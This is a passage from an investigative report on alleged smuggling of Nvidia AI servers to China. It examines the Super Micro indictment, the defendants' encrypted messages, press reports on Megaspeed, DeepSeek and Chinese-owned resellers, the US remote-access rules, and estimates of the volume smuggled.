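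The December 2026 indictment repeats the allegation that the conspirators used replicas to pass US inspections after the real servers had left, according to The Korea Times.

### What Sun admitted

Sun pleaded guilty to four conspiracies, but the published reports do not say that he admitted each allegation about the dummy servers. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun admitted helping to divert the servers. Constantin and AsiaOne both cite the indictment for the dummy servers and the hair dryer, so those details remain allegations unless the plea agreement or the court transcript confirms them.

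Sun probably admitted at least some of this conduct, judging by two of the counts. One is conspiracy to defraud the United States, and the December inspection is the clearest example in the published allegations of Sun deceiving a government agency in person. The other is conspiracy to obstruct justice, which could also concern the inspection but could equally concern something he did after learning of a criminal investigation, such as hiding evidence.

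| Alleged deception | Person prosecutors link to it | Admitted by Sun? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting compliance holds lifted | Liaw and Chang | No admission reported |
| "Friendly" auditor and false leases | Chang | No admission reported |
| Replicas at the August 2025 audit | The defendants collectively | No specific admission reported |
| Replicas and stickers in December 2025 | Sun and Broker-1 | Probably within the counts he admitted; details not reported |
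| False statements to the Commerce Department officer | Sun | Probably within the counts he admitted; details not reported |

### Super Micro's claim that it was deceived

Super Micro says the defendants deceived it too. In a letter of 26 March 2026, its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" by the allegations, and that the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its compliance controls. The company cut ties with the three men, Liaw resigned from the board, and Deanna Luna became acting chief compliance officer, according to Nonpro Archive.

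The prosecutors' account supports part of this claim. They allege that the conspirators set up the replicas specifically to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team. The conspirators would not have needed thousands of replicas to convince people who already knew about the scheme. The repeated holds also suggest that at least some of the staff were trying to do their jobs.

The claim is harder to apply to Super Micro as a whole, because two of the people accused of deceiving it were a founder who sat on its board and a manager in its Taiwan office. Under US law, a company can be held criminally responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, even against its policies, if they act at least partly for its benefit. Jay Clayton, then the US attorney in Manhattan, said the aim of the scheme was "to drive sales and generate revenues". Those revenues went to Super Micro, which prosecutors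 have not charged.

In April 2026 the independent directors announced an inquiry into the alleged conduct and the company's wider trade-compliance programme. Scott Angel, the lead independent director, and Tally Liu, who chaired the audit committee, ran it with help from the law firm Munger, Tolles & Olson and the consultancy AlixPartners. When it ended in August, the company said the inquiry had found no evidence that its current senior managers had known of the scheme.

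It is not publicly known who agreed to lift the April 2025 hold, what evidence they relied on, or whether they believed it. The company's claim that it was deceived would apply to that decision if they trusted a false lease or a friendly auditor's report. If they still had doubts but gave way to a director, the problem was how authority worked inside the company.

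## What the defendants' messages show about their secrecy

The false papers, labels and replicas were meant to deceive outsiders. In phone messages to each other, several defendants allegedly wrote openly about China and the hidden buyers. Such messages are valuable to prosecutors because they have to prove what each defendant knew, and shipping records seldom show that.

The defendants sent many of their messages through encrypted apps. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the participants' devices can read it, but it doesn't protect the message once investigators have one of the phones or a participant's help.

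### The "GPU Partnership" group

When Kelly landed at Newark airport from Rome on 13 February 2026, border officers stopped him and kept his laptop and phone. The phone held a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership", in which he, Zheng and English allegedly discussed getting servers to China through Thailand, according to CRN. CRN does not date the messages, but both of the group's orders had failed by the end of 2024, so Kelly had probably kept some of them for more than a year.

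In one message, Zheng wrote "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and asked for some lines to be dropped. Those lines, which he pasted into the chat, referred to "a few customers in China but it's a banned country for distribution" and to a "pass through partner" for customers there. He was evidently editing a description of the business that somebody had drafted for an outsider. The message is strong evidence that he knew about the restrictions and wanted to hide the Chinese customers.

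English's messages are harder to interpret. He wrote, "Only thing I ask is nothing illegally is going on", and said he would want that in writing. He added that he was not calling the deal illegal, but that the hardware was "like gold", that the supplier was "very strict who gets these", and that he could not risk their partnership. These messages could have come from an honest dealer or from a suspicious one who wanted something to show later.

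If English had already read Zheng's instruction about China when he signed either certification for the Thai orders, a written promise from his partners would not help him much.

### Liaw's texts to Shao and Sun

In March 2026 the US Department of Justice said that Liaw, Chang and Sun had used "encrypted messaging applications" throughout the scheme to coordinate with Company-1's executives and with brokers. The participants allegedly discussed how many servers Company-1 should order, where in China to send them, and how to hide the scheme from the manufacturer's compliance team and the US authorities. At the same time, some of them allegedly sent false messages that presented Company-1 as the end user.

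The March announcement did not quote any of these messages. The December indictment quotes several of Liaw's texts, which Inquisitr reports:

- On about 1 April 2025, some five weeks after the manufacturer put its hold on Megaspeed, Liaw thanked Shao "for bringing big business!"
- Later that month he asked for "a picture of the beautiful boss". Shao sent a group photograph that included Megaspeed's former chief executive, and confirmed that it showed the boss's home.
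- In July he told Shao that the manufacturer was starting to accept orders for Nvidia-equipped servers, and urged him to order 256 quickly to "Catch up the early market share!"
- Later he sent a screenshot of an October 2025 *New York Times* article whose headline asked whether China was buying banned Nvidia chips. Shao answered with a sobbing emoji.

None of these four exchanges mentions a licence or a shipment to China, and salespeople often thank brokers and press them for orders. The photograph is more useful to prosecutors because it connects Shao with Megaspeed's head when Liaw's own employer had put Megaspeed on hold. The screenshot shows that Liaw had seen a public accusation by the autumn, but not what he knew in the spring. The emoji could mean guilt or dismay at bad publicity.

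Liaw allegedly texted Sun that Megaspeed was the real buyer. This text is much more damaging, because Sun had already told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the compliance checks. If the text is genuine, prosecutors don't have to infer from a photograph who the hidden customer was.

It is not publicly known how investigators obtained the texts. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun in March, and Sun pleaded guilty two months before the new indictment, so the texts could have come from a seized phone or from Sun himself.

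### What Yuan's inspectors were to leave out

The Yuan complaint contains the longest published record of private messages, which Fox quotes in certified translations from Mandarin. On 21 May 2025, a colleague added Yuan to a group chat about recovering the GPUs that had gone missing from the New Jersey warehouse. The chat's members still thought the undercover agent was a thief.

On 23 May an employee of the Shenzhen technology company asked Yuan to make sure that his inspectors did not reveal "where the merchandise is going", mention the group's side in China or say who had arranged the visit. Yuan replied, "Alright." The U.S. Department of Justice describes the exchange as an agreement to direct inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China.

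Fox does not report whether Yuan passed the instruction on. The instruction was also meant to keep information from the supposed thief, and people paying a thief have ordinary reasons to tell him as little as possible. The exchange is therefore better evidence that Yuan knew of the Chinese connection than that he was trying to mislead the government.

The man negotiating with the federal agent over an encrypted application was much less discreet. He confirmed that "his lawyer" had, at his request, sent the warehouse's owner a legal letter claiming the goods for a Colorado company. The group's own planning document later called that company a shell. The man also asked the agent to write a fictitious invoice so that the American company sending the $1 million could justify the payment.

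Some members hid their identities better than others. Fox could not name four of the people in the chats and calls them "unidentified" users. He linked another member to the Shenzhen company partly through a profile picture of a large group holding the company's banner.

Yuan seems to have been among the more cautious. When the Shenzhen side wanted his employee to replace the Nvidia labels on the separate batch of 85 A100s with fake ones, a colleague wrote that Yuan did not want the fake labels used because "there could be problems". The employee, who was the government's informant, removed the Nvidia labels and gave them to agents, but did not attach the fake ones.

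### Stories for the investigators

After agents openly detained the New Jersey goods on 28 May, the group began to discuss what to tell the authorities. One colleague suggested that if investigators contacted an inspector, he should say the company had sent him to take an inventory, which was true but left out the customer.

Yuan replied by asking how the Hong Kong logistics company was connected to the goods. He may have organised the inspection without knowing who owned them, which would help his defence. But he then said they needed to work out what to say, so he may have been asking what connection they should claim.

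The same day, another member reported telling a representative "to just say they don't know anything". Five minutes later someone wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone." "Delete everyone" probably meant removing the members, which would not normally erase messages already on their phones. Fox does not say whether anyone did it. By 6 June Yuan was in a new chat named "Responding to U.S. Cargo Detention Issues".

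On 5 June, Yuan's superior had circulated a document with several possible histories for the equipment. In one, a Singapore company bought it from an American supplier and sold it to the Colorado company, which leased it to Yuan's company. Another added a sublease to a second American company. Both ended with a user in the United States, so neither included an export to China.

The longer planning document of 6 June said there was "no way to explain" how the group had obtained 100 H200 cards, which belonged to another owner, and 29 motherboards. It also included a question, apparently for an American lawyer, about whether "the path of transaction we designed" broke US export rules, given that Yuan's company had Chinese capital behind it. The word "designed" suggests that the group made up the transaction, because a company that had really bought the goods could have checked its records.

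Fox does not allege that anyone told this story to the Bureau of Industry and Security. On 7 June the superior sent Yuan a voice note telling him to forget "that matter of the merchandise today", because people at a meeting had thought it "too risky". He could have meant either the invented purchase or the 85 A100s, which the bureau had detained the day before.

### Sun's obstruction count

In the Liaw case, Sun allegedly told a false story to a Commerce Department officer at the December 2025 inspection. The obstruction count in his plea presumably concerns that inspection, but AsiaOne mentions both without connecting them, and no published account of the plea identifies the conduct behind the count.

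The inspection could qualify, since federal obstruction law covers some attempts to mislead a government agency as well as interference with a court case. The criminal investigation may also have begun by then. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the government had been investigating for "over a year" when he announced the new indictment on 8 December 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. His statement does not show whether Sun knew of an investigation when he met the officer.

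The obstruction count against Sun may not be based on the replicas and the hair dryer. Prosecutors already knew about both when they left obstruction out of the March charges. They also left it out of the December indictment of Liaw and Chang, although they still accuse the group of using replicas to pass inspections. The count may instead be based on something Sun did with someone else, such as Broker-1, or on later conduct that prosecutors have not described. It may also have come out of plea negotiations, in which lawyers can agree to attach a new charge to old facts.

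### Messages in the other cases

The Justice Department's announcement of the Geng case also cites incriminating messages, found on phones seized from Geng and Yang, about sending chips to China through Malaysia to evade US law. In the Lui case, the closest equivalent is the alleged co-conspirator's email to a Malaysian official, which was not really private. The Justice Department's account of the Ho case emphasises fake contracts and wire transfers.

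| Case | Channel | How investigators got the messages | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng | WhatsApp group | Border search of Kelly's phone | Hiding Chinese customers |
| Liaw | Encrypted applications and texts | Not disclosed | Orders, destinations and the hidden buyer |
| Yuan | Encrypted group chats | Partly through an undercover agent and probably an informant | Recovering the goods and explaining them |
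| Geng | Phones | Seizure of the phones | Shipping through Malaysia |
| Lui | Email | Not disclosed | Onward sale to a buyer in China |

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that investigators broke the encryption in any of these cases.

### Amateurs or selected evidence

The messages suggest that the defendants in the "GPU Partnership" group, at least, were amateurs. They spelled out the restriction in a chat, never received a server, and left the evidence on a phone that one of them carried through an American airport.

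It fits the Liaw case less well. People who allegedly staged thousands of replicas also named the hidden buyer in a text. In a scheme involving several companies, somebody has to pass on quantities and addresses, and Shao and Chang, who were outside the United States, may have felt they had little to fear from American investigators. Careless messages are weak evidence of how well the same people hid the goods.

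The other explanation is that prosecutors choose what the public sees. Fox states that his affidavit does not contain everything he knows, and the few dozen quoted lines may come from thousands. But the filings also include less damaging lines. The Zheng papers include English's demand that nothing illegal happen, and Fox quotes Yuan's remark that the response should be "based on the facts".

Prosecutors also choose whom to charge, and messages may matter more to that choice than to finding the scheme. Agents learned of the New Jersey warehouse before they had Yuan's chats. In the Zheng case, the anonymous tip reached the Commerce Department in early 2024, but the arrests came in March 2026, less than six weeks after the search at Newark. That timing makes it likely that the phone helped turn a long-standing suspicion into a criminal case, although the government may already have been preparing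 charges and the search may have been part of that work. Investigators might still only suspect a similar group if they never obtained its messages.

That makes the second explanation more convincing for the cases as a whole, although a prosecution can succeed without a revealing chat. The Justice Department's summary of Hsu's guilty plea cites false shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers, but quotes no messages.

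## Schemes reported by journalists and researchers but not charged

Journalists and researchers have described several other ways in which Chinese companies allegedly got restricted chips. They cannot seize phones or order banks to hand over records, as prosecutors can, so they rely on customs data, company registers, visits to offices and data centres, and anonymous sources. Some of these methods would be crimes if the reports are accurate. Others were lawful at the time, although the rules have since changed.

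### Data centres emptied after inspection

The most elaborate scheme reportedly supplied DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. According to The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* (2025), DeepSeek was developing its next major model with several thousand chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Six anonymous people said that smugglers first sent the chips to data centres in countries that could legally buy them, then took the servers apart and brought the equipment into China in pieces.

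Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarised the claim that the equipment left only after server hardware developers had inspected it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, dealers then moved the parts through customs under false pretences and reassembled the servers in China. They reportedly used eight-GPU servers because these are easier to transport and maintain. Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in cabinet-sized racks of 72.

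An inspector at such a site would have seen real, working servers with the correct serial numbers, whereas visitors to Company-1's warehouses in the Liaw case allegedly saw replicas. Only a later visit could have revealed that the servers were gone. The method would also have been expensive, since somebody had to pay for space, power and installation before removing the servers.

Sending the servers on to China without a licence would be an illegal reexport under US law. Whether the original purchase was also a crime would depend on what the buyer intended. Its end-user statement was false if the buyer already planned to empty the data centre when it signed, but could have been true if the buyer decided to do so later.

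The evidence is hard to assess because nobody has publicly identified the data centres, the dealers or even the countries. Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components* mentions Southeast Asia and says DeepSeek had bought chips through indirect channels for two years, but it relies on The Information. The many other outlets that repeated the story also relied on The Information, so all the coverage depends on the same six people.

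DeepSeek does not appear to have answered the report publicly, and it is not named as a buyer in any of the American cases announced by early December 2026. Singapore's fraud case had prompted similar speculation in 2025, but Shanmugam, the minister, did not link that case to DeepSeek or any other Chinese buyer, according to Fortune.

Nvidia rejected the story, telling CNBC that it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" of "phantom data centers" built to deceive it, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled Nvidia Chips*. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" (Alleyne 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims ‘Far-Fetched’*) but promised to follow up any tips. Reuters reported around the same time that Nvidia was developing a feature to track the location of its Blackwell chips.

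Three months later, prosecutors unsealed the charges against Liaw. Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech* mentioned the "far-fetched" remark when it covered the charges. The charges describe a different method, so they do not confirm the DeepSeek story, but they weaken Nvidia's objection. If people were willing to stage thousands of replicas for an audit, it is less surprising that others might set up real servers for one.

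### Chinese-owned companies in California

CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers with Chinese owners, RiCloud AI and Aivres. According to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), the reporters used dozens of corporate filings and court records. C4ADS, a research nonprofit in Washington, did the analysis at the reporters' request.

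RiCloud, based in San Jose, is an Nvidia "preferred partner", which gives it access to high-end GPUs and technical support. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* that RiCloud's parent is Yuxing InfoTech, a Shenzhen company. Yuxing's chief executive reportedly has a degree from a university run by the Chinese military, but that does not show where any chips went.

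RiCloud also agreed to lease $120 million worth of Nvidia-powered servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that had made a profit of only $609,000 the year before. A seller following BIS's guidance would want to know why a whisky company needed AI servers and how it would pay for them. The company may have had an innocent reason, such as a plan to enter the data-centre business, and Deutscher does not report that the servers went to China.

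Nvidia's sales to RiCloud were domestic because both companies are in the United States. Nvidia records them that way, according to Faisal. An export licence may be needed when the buyer sends the chips abroad. Some of the Chinese-owned companies leased or sold chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Until November 2026, a sale to a genuine Malaysian user generally needed no licence. A lease is harder to classify because a company with a Chinese parent would still own the servers, and since 2023 the rules have covered such companies wherever they are.

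From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia, according to a *New York Times* investigation that Asia Times summarised in September 2026. Computers with Blackwell chips made up more than $3 billion of that. The servers reportedly ended up serving Chinese customers, who may have used them over the internet. Such remote use was generally lawful, so the figures alone do not show smuggling.

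The concern about Aivres comes from its connection with Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States put on its Entity List in 2023. Inspur renamed its American subsidiary Aivres after the listing, according to *Chinese Tech Giant Circumvents U.S. AI Chip Export Controls via U.S. Subsidiary* (2026), an OECD incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary. Tom's Hardware reports only that some people claim Inspur owns part of Aivres. Legal experts told The New York Times, for *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was based in California and recorded its sales as an American company. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered the newspaper's questions.

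The OECD entry mentions federal investigations, but AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) notes that the US government had not accused RiCloud or Aivres of wrongdoing. No charges against either company had become public by early December 2026.

CBS also examined a third company, Topmost. Deutscher reports that Topmost has links to a California businessman whom prosecutors recently indicted for smuggling GPUs. Deutscher does not name the man, but Greg Lui fits that description. Topmost's website called it an authorised reseller for 2CRSi, a server maker. In October 2026, 2CRSi disclosed a grand jury subpoena about a client that, it said, "we ourselves had reported to the authorities". It is unclear whether that client was Topmost.

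Companies such as RiCloud have needed a licence for most of these sales since the November 2026 rule took effect. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping GPU servers to four countries in the region, perhaps temporarily. In July, before these changes, C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) called for stronger checks on intermediaries and for chip makers to verify who finally received their products.

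### Chip sellers inside China

Other reporters have looked for restricted chips on sale in China. In 2024 Reuters examined Chinese tenders, which are public requests for suppliers, and found that buyers had obtained restricted Nvidia chips in servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. The 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers, according to the South China Morning Post, which carried the report. None of the buyers or retailers answered Reuters' questions.

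Reuters could not determine whether the sellers had bought the chips before the United States tightened its rules in late 2023, so they could have been selling old stock. Nvidia said the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions, and that they amounted to a negligible fraction of its worldwide sales. The server makers said they had obeyed the law or would investigate.

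In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese distributors were openly selling Nvidia's B200 chips, and that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia processors had reached China in three months. It based the report on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. The B200 has needed a licence for China since its release, so distributors could not have stocked up on it before a ban. If the chips were genuine and nobody had a licence, somebody must have broken US export law to get them there.

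That person was not necessarily the distributor in China. Lawyers told the *Financial Times* that buying and selling the chips inside China was legal under Chinese law if someone had paid the import duties. US rules forbid people from dealing in goods they know were exported illegally, but American authorities have little power over a distributor who stays in China. This may help explain why the sellers could advertise openly while the defendants in the American cases allegedly went to such lengths to hide what they were doing.

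Nvidia did not deny outright that smuggled chips were on sale, but told the *Financial Times* that building data centres from them was a losing proposition because it supported only authorised products. In March 2026 it gave Gizmodo a similar answer about the Liaw charges, adding that "the enforcement mechanisms are rigorous and effective". A lack of support may make smuggled servers less useful, but it does not show that few people buy them. If The Decoder is right that dealers chose smaller servers partly because they were easier to maintain, some buyers were willing to do without Nvidia's support.

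Chinese military organisations have also advertised for Nvidia chips. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes an analysis by WireScreen, a company that provides data on Chinese businesses, of six years of procurement records. The records suggest that the military openly tried to acquire restricted American technology. Jensen Huang has said that the Chinese military does not rely on Nvidia's chips. The records do not settle whether he is right, because a procurement notice is good evidence that a buyer wanted a chip but does not prove that anyone delivered one.

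### Renting chips in a foreign data centre

A Chinese company can use a GPU without importing it by renting time on servers in another country, sending its data over the internet and downloading the results. The servers stay where they are, so nobody has to deceive customs.

For years US export rules did not forbid giving Chinese companies remote access to servers in other countries. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity remotely was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Letting a Shanghai company use a server in Jakarta was therefore not a crime, even though sending the same server to Shanghai without a licence could be.

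INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in 32 server racks that an Indonesian company operated in Jakarta, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation summarised by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, the California company in the CBS report. Lawyers said the arrangement was completely legal.

An arrangement the size of INF Tech's, with 2,300 GPUs, now needs a licence under the November 2026 rule. About 330 B200s would reach the rule's threshold for computing power supplied to Chinese companies, and INF Tech's GPUs would provide roughly seven times that amount.

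If a data centre takes on such a customer after the servers have arrived, its owner or operator also needs a licence, even if the original export was lawful. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold, according to Morrison Foerster, so a customer using several connected sites can exceed it without using much at any one of them. Data centres that already had large Chinese customers when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

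Smaller rentals remain lawful without a licence, as do rentals for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that this software does not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese video company could therefore still rent thousands of GPUs to recommend clips, but the data centre would need a licence before the company used them to train a large language model.

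It is less certain how the government will treat large rentals from before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of those rentals "contestable". Until a court rules on those assertions, reports of past rentals should not be counted as reports of smuggling.

The change seems to have affected the market quickly. CNBC reported in late November that companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia GPUs up for sale since the announcement, including thousands of B300s. Deutscher, who relays the report, says the chips were believed to be for data centres with Chinese customers.

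### What reporters found at Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the best test of this kind of reporting because journalists investigated it more than a year before prosecutors described its alleged role in court. For its October 2025 article, The New York Times interviewed more than 30 people, visited sites in four countries and examined shipping and company records.

Megaspeed began in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company partly owned by the Chinese government, split off its overseas business. Company registers listed the new owner as a shell company belonging to a Singaporean director, James Tan. At the shell company's address, reporters found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. At Megaspeed's office, a human resources manager said most of the directors were in China and most of the clients were Chinese.

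Malaysian import records show that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, worth nearly $2 billion in total. Aivres supplied most of it. One shipment contained $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips. The address on the records was a run-down shopfront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign.

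None of this was necessarily illegal. If Megaspeed was a Singaporean company, it could legally buy the chips and keep them in Malaysia or Indonesia, even to serve customers in China. If it was secretly still a Chinese subsidiary, it needed a licence to buy them. Sending the chips on to China would have required a licence no matter who owned the company.

The evidence that Megaspeed had sent chips to China was weaker. A BIS official visited its Malaysian data centre in September 2024, and three anonymous people said Nvidia equipment there was still in boxes. Unopened boxes worried investigators because a company can show them to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. The same people said US officials suspected some chips had gone to China but lacked conclusive evidence.

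Megaspeed told the newspaper that it complied fully with the law, including US export rules. Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders, that Nvidia staff had visited the company several times, and that a visit that same week had "found no evidence of diversion". Nvidia also described Megaspeed's business as "a small commercial cloud", though Megaspeed had bought nearly $2 billion of equipment in about a year.

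Nvidia's answer confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed orders for months but did not explain why. Nvidia had put the company on its no-sell list in June 2025, four months before the article. Jensen Huang testified in December 2026 that Megaspeed had refused to open some boxes, according to a Fortune article that Oreskovic cites.

Both statements could be true, since a refusal to open a box does not prove that its contents are missing. But readers in October 2025 learned only that Nvidia had found no diversion, not that it had stopped selling to the customer. That omission is a reason for caution about Nvidia's assurances on this customer.

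### How the indictment compares with the reporting

The table compares the newspaper's main claims with the published allegations from the December 2026 indictment.

| Claim in October 2025 | Evidence for it | In the indictment |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Megaspeed's chips may have gone to China | Anonymous sources, who said officials had no conclusive evidence | Extended: the defendants allegedly diverted servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers |
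| Nobody could say where Megaspeed's money came from | Company and trade records left the source unclear | Partly answered: Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed |
| Aivres supplied most of the chips | Malaysian import records | Not mentioned; the charges concern Super Micro servers |
| Equipment was still in boxes in September 2024 | Three anonymous people | Not mentioned, though Huang's testimony about boxes is similar |
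| Megaspeed may still have hidden Chinese ties | Company registers and interviews | Customers in China alleged, some with military ties; ownership not addressed |
| Megaspeed served Chinese customers remotely | Interviews and data-centre records | Not mentioned |

The newspaper identified the right company, if the charges are true, but it did not find the scheme that prosecutors later described. Neither Shao nor Liaw appears in the article. The import records covered only what Speedmatrix bought in its own name, mostly from Aivres, so someone searching customs data for Megaspeed or Speedmatrix would probably have missed the servers that Shao allegedly ordered through his own companies.

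For the same reason, the indictment does not establish that the Aivres servers went to China. Many of them may still be in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres, where Megaspeed could have legally rented them out.

The indictment is also not fully independent of the press reports. Some of the newspaper's sources were current and former officials who knew about the Commerce Department's inquiry, and prosecutors may have used evidence from that inquiry. The match between the article and the charges shows that officials continued to suspect Megaspeed and eventually persuaded a grand jury. A trial would test the evidence more thoroughly, but Megaspeed is not a defendant.

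Later reports about Megaspeed go beyond the charges. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (November 2026) mentioned reports that Alice Huang had helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to a headline in The Information, Jensen Huang's ties to her enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. Prosecutors have not published a total for Megaspeed that could confirm either figure.

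On the day prosecutors announced the new charges, the *New York Times* also reported that several Megaspeed executives had been in direct contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to Oreskovic. The newspaper's sources were in US intelligence. Shao, Liaw and Chang are not charged with espionage.

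## How charged and suspected schemes compare in size and skill

Courts and journalists know only about schemes that someone noticed. Several research groups have tried to estimate the whole trade, which is necessary to judge how much of the smuggling the charged cases represent.

### Estimates of the whole trade

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* in June 2025. The paper gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

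Erich Grunewald, the researcher who asked whether Lenovo should have looked harder at Hsu, built the model with Tim Fist. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each unknown, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to see how much the totals vary. The model covers two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers outside China and send them on. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying large quantities from server makers and passing some on. Grunewald and Fist based the number of fronts and their order sizes on reported cases where they could, but they had few cases.

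As a separate check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two of them can advertise the same servers.

The newest full estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. A chip's H100-equivalent value is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as more than two, so the number of actual chips is lower, about 466,000.

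Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. On the export side, it counted about 157,000 chips in diversions alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out those known to have failed. It reduced that number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divided by a detection rate, the share of all smuggling that prosecutors or journalists have found. This gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

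On the Chinese side, the paper multiplied the probable number of sellers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a seller. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents. The published figure combines this estimate with the paper's other one.

Nobody has measured the detection rate, which makes it the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI used a central value of about 25%, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, but a note gives 10% to 60%. If 150,000 H100-equivalents had reached China through known schemes, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 600,000. A rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000.

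Combining the two results also produced a narrower range than either had alone. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated, but the methods share some evidence, since five brokers and buyers appear in both lists.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, reached a lower total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates overlap, but they are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the same work.

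Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smugglers could have created this gap by declaring servers as other goods when exporting them from Malaysia. But two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons. For example, the importing country may record where goods were made, while the exporting country records only their next stop. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips.

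The highest figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million GPUs, assuming about one kilowatt each. That is three times Epoch AI's median number of chips, though it may include shipments from 2026.

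In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) cites The Information's reporting on Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Two people who know her told the outlet that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 restricted chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. If that is true and the shipments took place by the end of 2025, they would account for half of Epoch AI's median estimate. The implied price of about $31,000 per chip is plausible, but no court has heard the claim.

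C4ADS (2026) counted only the shipments and purchases it could find in documents. It identified 50 shipments of restricted GPUs, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says these counts "almost certainly understate" the true volume, since they miss shipments where the smuggler hid the model name.

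### From dollars to chips

Prosecutors usually give values in dollars, so comparing the charged cases with these estimates requires a price per server. Servers in English's first order averaged $227,000 each, and Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 per server. In October 2026, Malaysian customs seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, or roughly $407,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. A range of $230,000 to $400,000 seems reasonable for a server with eight GPUs.

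At those prices, the $2.5 billion that Company-1 allegedly spent would have bought 6,250 to 10,900 servers, containing about 50,000 to 87,000 GPUs. If many of the servers were the newest models at $500,000 each, the number of GPUs could be as low as 40,000. Epoch AI counts about 80,000.

The $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors specifically trace to China would have contained about 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs. But as Epoch AI points out, the indictment also says that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China. If "most" means at least half, at least 25,000 GPUs went there.

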